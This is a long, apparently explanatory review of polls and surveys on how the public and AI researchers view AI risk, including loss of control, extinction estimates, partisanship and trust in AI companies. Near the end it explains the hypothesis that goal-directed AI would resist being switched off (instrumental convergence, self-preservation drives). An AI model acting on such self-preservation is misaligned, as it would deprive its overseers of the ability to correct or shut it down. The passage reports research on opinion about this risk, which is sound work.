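Gao also described superhuman AI to respondents and asked whether it would ever be possible, and the answers support this interpretation. In mid-2025, 25% thought it would be, and about half a year later 35% did. If the polls reached similar people, at least 22% of Americans worry about losing control of AI without saying that superhuman AI is possible (57 minus 35). They may be thinking of the systems they already use, or of a society that relies on AI too heavily to switch it off. They may also be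 unsure what is possible and worry anyway.

Gao also found that 75% thought building superintelligent AI would be a bad idea and 6% a good one. Many of the 75% must therefore oppose something they do not say is possible. This is reasonable, because a person can doubt that a project will succeed and still want it stopped because of the harm it would do if it did.

Gao's figures call for more caution than Quinnipiac's. Gao does not name the polling firm used, because its terms forbid publishing results under its name, and the blog post gives no sample sizes for these questions. The respondents answer surveys online for rewards such as gift cards, and Gao weighted their answers to match the US population.

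One of the polls also shows, on a different subject, how little people's stated reasons can explain their views. People who would refuse to live forever mostly objected that it would cause overpopulation or inequality. When Gao repeated the question and stipulated that both problems were solved, the results barely changed. Gao guessed that people really objected to the general feel of the idea. No one has run a similar test in these polls on AI, such as asking people whether they would still oppose superintelligence if engineers had made loss of control impossible.

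### Reading the percentages together

Of the surveys in the table, Pew's open-ended question from June 2025 gives the lowest figure for worry about losing control of AI. Pew found that 57% of US adults rated AI's risks to society as high, and 17% of those gave doubts about human control as a main reason, so about 10% of all adults volunteered this worry.

| Survey | What respondents had to do to count | Share |
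|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | Rate AI's risks as high and volunteer doubts about control as a main reason | About 10% |
| Otto, latest round | Name AI among three possible causes of extinction | 24% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Choose autonomous agents over human misuse as the greater concern | 33% |
| nablatheta (Gao) | Report worry about losing control, from a list of risks | 57% |
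| Politico, September 2026 | See at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | About 67% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Say they are very or somewhat concerned about human survival | 73% |

The same person can count as fearful in one row and not in another without changing her opinions. Suppose a teacher rates AI's risks as high because her pupils no longer write their own essays. She gives Pew that reason and does not mention control. When the Observatory asks for three causes of extinction, she writes nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic. She fears criminals with AI more than she fears AI agents, so she is not in Quinnipiac's 33%. But when she sees loss of control on Gao's list, she says it worries her, and she tells Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned about human survival. Her brother, who talks about little except rogue AI, would count in every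 row.

If only a tenth of the population resembled the brother and a large majority resembled the teacher, surveys would produce a pattern much like the table's. Some of the differences between the rows have other causes. Pew's and Quinnipiac's surveys were fifteen months apart, and some people may have become more worried in that time. The rows also cover different dangers, since people could lose control of AI without dying out, and could die out because someone used AI exactly as intended.

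Pew's 10% is the best guide to how many people already have loss of control in mind when they think about AI's risks. The 24% shows how many connect AI with extinction unprompted, and the 33% shows how many would put autonomous agents ahead of human misuse if they had to choose. The 73% is more useful to a politician who plans to campaign on the danger, because it indicates how many voters might be receptive once somebody brings it up.

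### What people picture

When people describe the danger at length, they talk mostly about what other people will do with AI. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026) collected spoken answers to open questions from 1,087 US adults in March and April. They worried most often about weak regulation, lost jobs, and fake content that makes it hard to know what is true. A 52-year-old man from Ohio enjoyed using AI but thought it could be very dangerous "in the wrong hands". A few people expressed a fear of losing control when they remarked that even the executives and engineers who build AI do not seem to be in control of it.

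British answers are similar. In YouGov's open interviews with UK residents, 32% raised misuse and online harms such as fraud, deepfakes and abusive content. This was among the most emotionally charged topics.

Some people imagine AI taking over. One of Gao's respondents asked how anyone could hide from a robot that is smarter than humans and can see through walls. Others think of weapons. Slingshot's respondents leaned against AI in warfare when asked about it in general, but more supported than opposed its use to process targeting data in Iran. They distinguished between AI that analyses information and AI that makes the decision.

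Fear of dependence on AI is harder to measure, because Pew grouped answers about it with answers about laziness and lost thinking skills. Some people who gave these answers may fear a gradual loss of control, in which hospitals and power grids can't run without AI and nobody dares to turn it off. Pew's 17% would include them only if they also mentioned control directly.

Many people want human control over AI in ordinary situations too. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked who should read medical scans if AI alone were proven more accurate than a human. In response, 81% preferred a combination of AI and a human, 14% a human alone, and 3% AI alone. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which eight in ten wanted AI under human control. People may want this because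 they expect a takeover, or because they want a person to complain to when a computer rejects their insurance claim.

### How much the fear weighs

Most voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction do not name it as a top political issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026. Of all voters polled, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, and 25% thought so but did not name AI as one of their two top issues. Only 6% of all voters named it.

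By subtraction, about 2% of voters both expected extinction and named AI as a top issue. So about 7% of those who expected extinction named AI (2 of 27), compared with about 5% of all other voters (4 of 73). The figures are rounded, so this small difference may mean nothing. Believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to have made people barely more likely to treat it as a political priority.

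Jain suggests that the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. But "don't care" is too strong a conclusion. Respondents could name only two issues, and someone who expects extinction in fifty years may still worry more about this month's rent. Others may think no vote will make a difference. Some may have given the answer without having thought much about it before, as with Politico's "almost certain".

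AI looks far more important in polls that let people call any number of issues very important. In CNN's September poll, which used this format, nearly two-thirds of registered voters said that AI and data centres would be an extremely or very important factor in their vote for Congress, according to The Yeshiva World. They may have been thinking of a data centre planned for their own town.

Support for regulation may also show how serious people are about their concerns. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 91% considered it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. But slower development is hardly a sacrifice for the 64% who told the Associated Press and NORC that AI is developing too fast. A better test would be whether people still support regulation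 when it has drawbacks they mind, such as higher prices or losing access to a chatbot they use every day.

Fewer people want development to stop. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. The CBS poll also found that Americans would rather slow development than stop it. But Landymore reports that 48% in the Politico poll agreed that AI is now advanced enough to justify pausing development. Many of them might have chosen slower development if Politico had offered that option, as Quinnipiac did.

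People may strongly support restrictions on AI for reasons other than fear of extinction. Otto found that people who named AI as an extinction risk often favoured far-reaching measures such as a government-mandated pause, but so did some who had not. Otto still thinks majority support is unlikely for regulation aimed specifically at preventing extinction rather than job loss. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of adults supported independent standards and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 13% supported the standards without that concern. Distrust may be one of their reasons, since 74% of respondents had little or no trust in AI company leaders.

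## Who worries more: personal exposure, trust and values

Traits such as age, income and education explain little of the difference between people who worry about AI and people who don't. Attitudes to science and to technology companies predict worry better, although some of the survey questions about those attitudes come close to measuring worry itself. Almost all of this evidence is correlational.

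### Fear for one's own job

If personal exposure drives concern, people who could lose their own jobs should worry most. Many people feel exposed. In a June 2026 poll for Reuters, 53% of 4,531 US adults from a probability-based panel were very or somewhat concerned that AI would put them or someone in their household out of work (Ipsos, 2026). Jennifer Schalhoub, a freelance writer quoted in The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI* (2026), had recently lost a job writing letters to government officials and suspected that AI had played a part.

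But Ipsos also found that 73% were concerned about the increased use of AI in general. So at least 20% of adults (73 minus 53) worry about AI but not about a job in their own household, and they are more than a quarter of everyone who is concerned. They may still fear for their friends' jobs or the economy.

*Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, shows that in February and March, 29% of US adults worried about losing their own job or hours to AI. Another 30% were not working, so this was about 41% of those with jobs. People aged 30 to 49 were the most worried about their jobs (44%, compared with 29% of people under 30), but people under 30 were at least as negative about AI overall. Among people under 30, 53% expected AI to have a bad effect on the country over the next ten years, compared with 47% of those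 aged 30 to 49. If job fears drove overall opinion, the 30 to 49 group should have been the most negative. Among people over 65, most of whom had no job to lose, 32% expected a bad effect.

The results for education are also mixed. In Anthropic's Public Record survey, worry about job loss was nearly 10 points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those with a high school education or less. This fits the exposure theory, because AI can already do much of what graduates do at work. But in the June poll, fear that someone in the household would lose a job was similar across education levels, according to the London Mercury's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption*. Graduates may see AI as more of a threat to the labour market than to themselves.

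People may also fear losing more than their pay. For *What is Work For?* (2026), Julian Jacobs of Oxford University and Google DeepMind surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. A third of workers valued their job mainly for its own sake, and a fifth would turn down a guaranteed 120% of their salary to leave it. That share was about the same at every income level, which may help explain why fear for jobs isn't confined to people who can least afford to lose one.

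Jacobs also found that workers who thought AI was more likely to automate their job would quit for a lower guaranteed income, but warned that the direction of the link is unknown. Pessimistic people may accept less and also expect to be replaced. Pessimism could likewise produce a link between job fears and general worry about AI.

### Whether using AI calms people

People who use AI a lot worry less about it. Anthropic found that 54% of those who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who did not use it at all. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) surveyed 1,330 US adults in May 2024 and averaged each person's concern about eight possible outcomes of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then used a regression to estimate how concern varies with one characteristic among people who are alike in the others. Experience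 with tools such as ChatGPT was associated with a score 0.26 points lower, a small difference compared with the average score of 4.45.

The Annenberg survey suggests that heavy AI users differ from non-users mainly in the benefits they expect. In June and July, 29% of heavy users thought AI's overall effect on the country would be negative, compared with 54% of non-users. But the two groups were about equally pessimistic about jobs (57% and 58%) and privacy (69% and 68%). They differed far more on education, where 44% of heavy users and 14% of non-users expected AI to help.

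These findings don't show that using AI reduces worry, since people who worry less may use it more. Anthropic favours that explanation for the 6% of Americans who use AI daily both at work and at home. They worry less than average about every harm on its list, but nearly two-thirds call themselves early adopters of technology, compared with 30% of the public.

People may also stop using AI because they dislike it. Between Annenberg's two surveys, the share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, and the gap in pessimism between non-users and heavy users grew from 12 points to 25. Overall pessimism barely changed. If some sceptics had given up AI in those months, non-users as a group would have become more negative without anyone changing their mind. But each survey included only about 200 non-users, so chance may account for part of the change.

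Worry about AI has not fallen as more people have used it, which suggests that use does not have a strong calming effect. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who never used AI in everyday life dropped from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November. Yet Pew Research Center found that 50% of adults were more concerned than excited in June 2025 and 52% were a year later. Gallup (2026) reports that familiarity with AI and negative views of it both rose in every age group. Among people under 30, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in a year. Use might still calm people a little if something else, such as the news, alarmed them more. Researchers could test this by giving a random half of a group of non-users free access and training, then comparing how worried the two halves are some months later.

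### Data centres nearby

Data centres are the most visible part of the AI industry for many towns, and a plan to build one might turn people nearby against AI in general. The Annenberg surveys can partly test this. Opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61% between the spring and summer of 2026. The rise was about the same among the 1,241 people who answered both surveys, so it was not caused by a change in who responded. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, a difference within the margin of error.

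Many people thus turned against local data centres without becoming more pessimistic about AI. Heavy AI users opposed them almost as often as non-users did (60% and 64%), which also suggests that people had objections unrelated to AI itself, perhaps noise or electricity bills. However, the surveys did not record how far people lived from a data centre, and a large effect on the few who live beside one would barely show in a national average.

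### Distrust of AI companies

Most Americans distrust the companies that build AI. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 45% had no trust in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, and 3% had a lot. In Anthropic's survey, 15% trusted the companies to steer AI, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. A Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) found that 73% thought AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

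Totals like these don't show that distrust causes worry. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% distrusted the leaders and 73% feared for human survival, but the share who gave both answers could be anywhere from 47% to 73%. To test the theory, researchers have to check whether the same people are both distrustful and worried.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) draws on a 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults. Perceived risk was each respondent's average agreement with four statements, including that AI is likely to cause human extinction and that it may harm the respondent personally. People who trusted AI companies more tended to perceive less risk. The correlation was −0.39, so differences in trust can account for about 15% (0.39 squared) of the differences in perceived risk, without holding other factors fixed.

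Bullock and colleagues' regressions hold other factors fixed, but they predict support for restrictions on AI rather than worry. Demographic traits, politics and exposure to AI explained 6–8% of the variation in support. Adding trust in government, companies and AI technology raised this to 20–28%. People who trusted the companies were less likely to want AI development slowed, but this link shrank by about half after controlling for perceived risk. That would happen if distrustful people favour restrictions partly because they see more danger, or if fear of AI makes people distrust its makers.

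Palm and colleagues come closest to testing whether distrust causes worry when other factors are held fixed. They asked people whether Silicon Valley's innovators should have the freedom to innovate while planning for AI's side effects. Each extra point of agreement on a seven-point scale went with 0.17 points less concern, even among people of the same gender, education, income, party and religiosity. That adds up to about one point between the strongest disagreement and the strongest agreement, nearly four times the gap between men and women.

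The question is an imperfect measure of trust. Someone who thinks a company's managers are honest may still want the law to restrain them, and someone already frightened of AI has reason to oppose giving its inventors more freedom. The study therefore supports a link between worry and something like distrust, but does not show which comes first.

Distrust of other institutions could make AI more attractive. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, suggest that people who think their officials are corrupt may welcome AI because a machine seems fairer. For example, a shopkeeper who has to bribe an inspector might prefer to have a program issue the permits. People who trust their institutions may also welcome AI, because they expect competent oversight. The survey data in the paper cannot show how often people welcome AI for either reason.

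### Optimism about science

General optimism about science and technology is the most consistent predictor of a favourable view of AI. Flanders and Nungsari analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries to a World Values Survey question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Optimism about science was the strongest predictor overall and among the leading ones in every country. Palm and colleagues also found that people in the United States who thought science can overcome almost any problem were less concerned about AI than those who thought science creates new problems.

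Part of this link may be circular. AI is a prominent technology, so people who dislike it may have it in mind when they judge science and technology as a whole. Another strong predictor in Palm and colleagues' study is agreement that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. This predictor is more circular, because anyone worried about AI is likely to agree with that statement.

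Other values matter less, or matter differently from place to place. Flanders and Nungsari sorted respondents into eleven groups by their values and social position, not by their views on AI. The share with a favourable view of AI ranged only from 49% in the least favourable group to 62% in the most favourable, and most of the disagreement was within groups. In Palm and colleagues' survey, Americans who were more religious were slightly more concerned about AI, but worldwide, the countries with religious and traditional values had the most favourable average view of it.

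### What 8% of the variance means

Clearer Thinking's study of 403 Americans also tested a dozen personal traits, including age, gender, education, income, politics, religiosity and self-rated knowledge of AI. In *Study Report*, Travis M. found that these traits together explained 8% of the variance in people's average concern. Only being a woman and being spiritual clearly predicted more worry, and both effects were small.

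The 8% is a value of R², which compares a model's errors with the spread of people's scores:

R² = 1 − (variance of the errors) / (variance of the scores)

Without any information about a participant, the best guess of their level of concern is the overall average. Knowing all twelve traits reduces the variance of the errors in these guesses by 8%, but the typical error by only about 4%, because √0.92 is about 0.96. Some of that improvement is due to chance. Among 403 people, twelve traits with no connection to AI would be expected to "explain" about 3% of the variance (12/402), and the usual correction for this lowers the 8% to about 5%.

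The other 92% of the variation reflects everything the model left out, such as trust, temperament and experience with AI, as well as random error in the answers. A gender gap can be real even when R² is low. Palm and colleagues also found women more concerned, by 0.27 points on their seven-point scale. But many men worry more than the average woman, so gender is a poor guide to any one person's view.

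Travis M. found no detectable link, linear or curved, between self-rated knowledge and concern. Only ten of the 403 participants called themselves experts, so the study can't show whether real expertise makes a difference. People also often misjudge how much they know, and Palm and colleagues cite German research in which people who knew more about AI saw lower risks.

Some demographic patterns have also reversed. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) reviewed earlier research and reported that older people and conservatives tended to be more concerned. By October 2026, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60, according to Fortune's account of an AP-NORC poll. The age pattern also depends on the question asked. In May, CBS News (2026) found that younger Americans were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect AI to reduce the number of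 jobs, but Annenberg found them more likely to expect a bad effect on employment (69% of people under 30, compared with 50% of those over 65). A trait that predicts more worry in one year and less in another is unlikely to cause worry by itself. Young people may be more worried now because many are looking for a first job while employers try out AI.

### People who see danger in many places

Some people may worry about AI because they worry about hazards in general. In 1982, the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out the cultural theory of risk, which holds that people judge dangers according to their worldview. Someone alarmed by one technology should therefore tend to be alarmed by others.

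In *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026), Rafe and colleagues tested this with an August 2024 Pew survey that asked 5,255 US adults about both AI and road safety. They used latent class analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of answers without fixing the groups in advance, and found four groups: "Concerned Pragmatists" (43%), "Extreme Alarm" (29%), "Moderate Skeptics" (18%) and "AI Ambivalent" (11%).

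The groups that were more concerned about AI also rated driving hazards in their communities, such as speeding and drunk driving, as more serious. Drunk driving has nothing to do with AI, so part of the worry about AI probably reflects a broader sense of danger, a possibility Clearer Thinking's study had left open. But as in that study, a habit of choosing high ratings could produce the same pattern. A lasting disposition can explain why some people worry more than others, but not why a whole population becomes more worried within a few years.

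### Whether concern is becoming partisan

Until the end of 2025, party affiliation hardly predicted concern about AI. Palm and colleagues found no difference between Democrats and Republicans in May 2024, and Travis M. found no link between politics and overall concern in October 2025. Polls since then show a wider gap, especially from September 2026. That month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

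| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | Worried about job loss | 67% | 62% | 5 |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | AI will be bad for the US | 45% | 38% | 7 |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Ipsos, June 2026 | Concerned about increased use | 80% | 71% | 9 |
| Ipsos, June 2026 | Very concerned about increased use | 47% | 32% | 15 |
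| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | AI will be bad for the US | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 |

Some of the apparent growth comes from the choice of measure. Both Ipsos rows are based on the same answers to one question, but counting everyone who is concerned gives a gap of 9 points, while counting only the very concerned gives 15. YouGov's September figures also include only the strongest answer, so they make the parties look further apart than a milder threshold would.

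The questions about speed are easier to compare. The gap grew from 5 points around the start of June to about 25 in October, more than a small difference in wording would easily explain. Most of the change was among Republicans, who became less likely to think AI is moving too fast. The exact size of the shift is uncertain because the polls came from different organisations, but YouGov's figures on AI ending humanity also show a growing gap between liberals and conservatives.

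Party leaders may partly explain the gap. Fortune reports that President Trump has opposed slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage, and that 67% of Americans disapprove of how he handles AI. Republicans may be adopting his view, while Democrats may worry more because they distrust the government that would have to control AI. Differences in use can't explain the gap, since 38% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans told Ipsos they regularly use AI. The parties also disagreed about regulation before they disagreed much about the danger. In February and March, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI.

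The parties remain close on other points. Most Democrats and most Republicans in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers, and few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans.

Even with YouGov's 24-point gap between the parties, most of the disagreement is within them. Assuming equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, party accounts for only about 6% of the variance in whether they call the risks very serious. More than a quarter of Republicans call the risks very serious, and nearly half of Democrats do not.

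## What AI researchers worry about and why they disagree

When asked to name their biggest worry about AI, researchers most often mention people using it to cause harm, and only about 3% mention existential risk. When a different team asked researchers for probabilities, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Both results can be right, because researchers may consider a danger less pressing than fake news and still think it is far too likely.

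### One top worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, run by a team at University College London (UCL). In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers posted to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. They analysed answers from 4,260 of them, of whom 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 81% were men.

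The team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories by hand. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). Existential risk (3.4%) ranked below hype (5.1%) and the public's poor understanding of AI (5.4%). Another 1.4% said nothing worried them.

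Researchers and the British public agree closely about harms when they choose from a list. In both groups the top three were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They differ much more about how AI's benefits compare with its risks. Among the researchers, 87% thought the benefits outweigh or balance the risks and 9% thought the risks were greater. Among the public, the figures were 57% and 28%. The researchers came from 92 countries and the public sample only from Britain, but the UCL team found no substantial differences between the British researchers and the others.

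Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) found a similar pattern among 2,352 AI scientists, according to O'Donovan and colleagues. Bao and colleagues grouped scientists and members of the public by how they rated AI's risks and benefits. About 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% of scientists were simply positive, compared with 4% of the public. A single scale from optimism to pessimism would hide the fact that many scientists who are enthusiastic about AI also think it is dangerous.

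### What the 3.4% leaves out

The UCL team concludes that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. Responsible AI UK's public account of the survey, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers "Our survey suggests not", which is broader than the evidence supports.

One problem is that the team divided worries about advanced AI among several categories.

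| Category in the UCL survey | What it covers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | Whether AI follows human values and stays under control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | Development of superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Safety | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation | 1.0% |

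The five shares add up to 12%, but an answer could count in up to three categories, so the true total lies between 4% and 12%. It is probably nearer the top of that range, because the categories in this survey seldom overlapped much. For example, the shares for malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8%, and nearly 25% of answers fell into at least one of them. But some answers in the vaguer categories may not have been about losing control. Counting only alignment, existential risk and disempowerment gives at most 8.4%, about the same as misinformation. On either count, harm from human use was a much more common concern.

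The question also asked for only one worry, so a researcher who wrote "misinformation" may have feared extinction too. A researcher who worries about human misuse does not necessarily think AI is a normal technology, since a terrorist who used a very capable system to design a virus would also be a malicious user.

Other answers don't fit the "normal technology" reading well. Fifty-one percent of the researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The survey did not define AGI, so some may have meant something modest by it. But the belief was linked to what people feared. About 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as a concern, compared with 1% of those who did not. For hype, the figures were 2% and 10%.

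The survey is also more than two years old. Its respondents answered before AI agents could finish a day's programming work on their own, so the 3.4% may not reflect what they would write now.

### Asking for a probability

Katja Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports its October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues, conducted within a year of ChatGPT's release. Each respondent received one of three questions about the chance of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

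| Cause named in the question | Median answer | Share who gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The figure in the second row should not be higher than the one in the first, because any extinction that results from people failing to control AI also results from AI advances. Different people answered each question, and the wording probably affected their guesses. The table is good evidence that many researchers took the danger seriously, but poor evidence for any exact probability.

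The researchers' answers also varied widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer to the first question of 16.2%, more than three times the median of 5%. Five researchers who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65% would produce that mean and median, even though only one of them would consider extinction likely.

AI Impacts also asked 1,345 of the researchers to rate how much concern 11 scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, smaller dangers included. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Manipulation of public opinion followed at 79%, then authoritarian rulers controlling their populations and dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73% each). A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh. This order closely resembles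 the UCL team's, so the two surveys conflict much less than their headlines do.

Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. But almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

### Objections to the survey and the reply

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the further objection that speculation about extinction draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. This objection could be true even if the survey measured researchers' beliefs perfectly.

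Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few people can have quit in protest at the questions about extinction. Grace also found the same 5% median among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is strong evidence that committed activists did not produce the result.

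It doesn't rule out every bias, since 85% of the people invited never took part. Grace's small, informal attempt to find out why suggested that perhaps a tenth of them stayed away because of their opinions. The audience at the public event at Harvard University shows how much selection can matter in an extreme case. They had chosen to attend a discussion of existential risk, and before it began they gave a mean probability of 50.5% in answer to nearly the same question.

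The UCL survey has a similar weakness, since the team analysed answers from only 4.3% of the people it invited (4,260), which explains why AI Impacts puts the response rate at 4%. The corresponding rate for the AI Impacts survey was about 15%. The UCL survey's reported rate of 7.6% is higher because it counts all 7,595 people who started the questionnaire.

It is harder to establish what respondents mean by "5%". In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, one group read examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who used the ordinary percentage format. AI Impacts objects that someone who means a tiny number would enter 0% or 1% rather than 5%, and that nobody has replicated the finding. Grace concedes that experts' forecasts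 are inconsistent, and that many respondents may have had permanent disempowerment in mind rather than literal extinction.

Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, give lower estimates than AI experts. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% among AI experts. Superforecasters know less about AI, but the AI experts had no comparable forecasting record.

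### Surveys since 2024

AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024, but its FAQ lists the results only as "coming soon". A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed a different group of 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. In this method, participants rate each risk anonymously, read one another's reasons, and can revise their ratings in later rounds.

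The experts rated 24 risks over the next five years, assuming nobody takes new precautions. They expected the most severe harm from dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was 21.5%.

This looks far more alarming than the UCL result partly because "catastrophe" had a much lower threshold than extinction. Either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses would qualify. The category of dangerous capabilities also covers harm from criminals and accidents as well as from AI systems with the wrong goals. Many of the experts became co-authors of the study, and people who will spend three rounds rating AI risks are probably more interested in them than the average researcher. The experts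 also gave each of the 24 risks a more than 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even with practical precautions. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of belief rather than as calibrated forecasts.

There are signs that researchers have become more cautious about the speed of AI development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% said faster progress would. The two surveys used different questions and samples, so comparing them can't show how far opinion has moved.

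### AI as a tool or as an agent

Researchers may disagree largely because they have different ideas of what an advanced AI system would be. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts, mostly academics, and found two clusters of beliefs. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool and tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the other cluster expect advanced AI to act as an agent and develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

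These beliefs support one another. A system without goals has no reason to resist being switched off, and the main danger is whoever is using it. But almost any goal would give a system a reason to stay on, because it can't achieve anything once it is off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as survival.

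Only 21% of the experts knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard the name. (The paper's abstract says that 21% "had heard of" it, which understates their familiarity with it.) Experts who knew less about such ideas tended to be less concerned, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement.

The evidence that unfamiliarity with safety concepts leads people to dismiss the risks is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. About a tenth of the sample were AI safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. They know these concepts and worry about the risks, so they could have produced much of the correlation. Causation could also run the other way, since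 people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it.

Field's experiment also gives the theory little support. Participants read one of four texts, including a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about AI's goals and a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. None of the texts changed opinions much. Such a brief exposure is a weak test, but the result is what one would expect if the two camps differ in their basic picture of AI.

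Agreement on broad statements can hide this division. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the abstract gives 78%), and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. A person can consistently think that engineers should take a danger seriously and that journalists exaggerate it.

### Reasons in public warnings

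The best-known warning, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, is a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The organisers kept it short so that people who disagreed about other matters could sign it. It shows that its signatories took the danger seriously, but it doesn't give their reasons.

Later statements are more specific. In a 2024 article in *Science*, the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and their co-authors warned that companies were building systems that act and pursue goals on their own. The dangers they listed included large-scale social harms, malicious uses and an irreversible loss of human control. Bengio and Hinton also signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can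 be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement cited concerns ranging from people becoming economically obsolete and losing their freedom to national security risks and human extinction.

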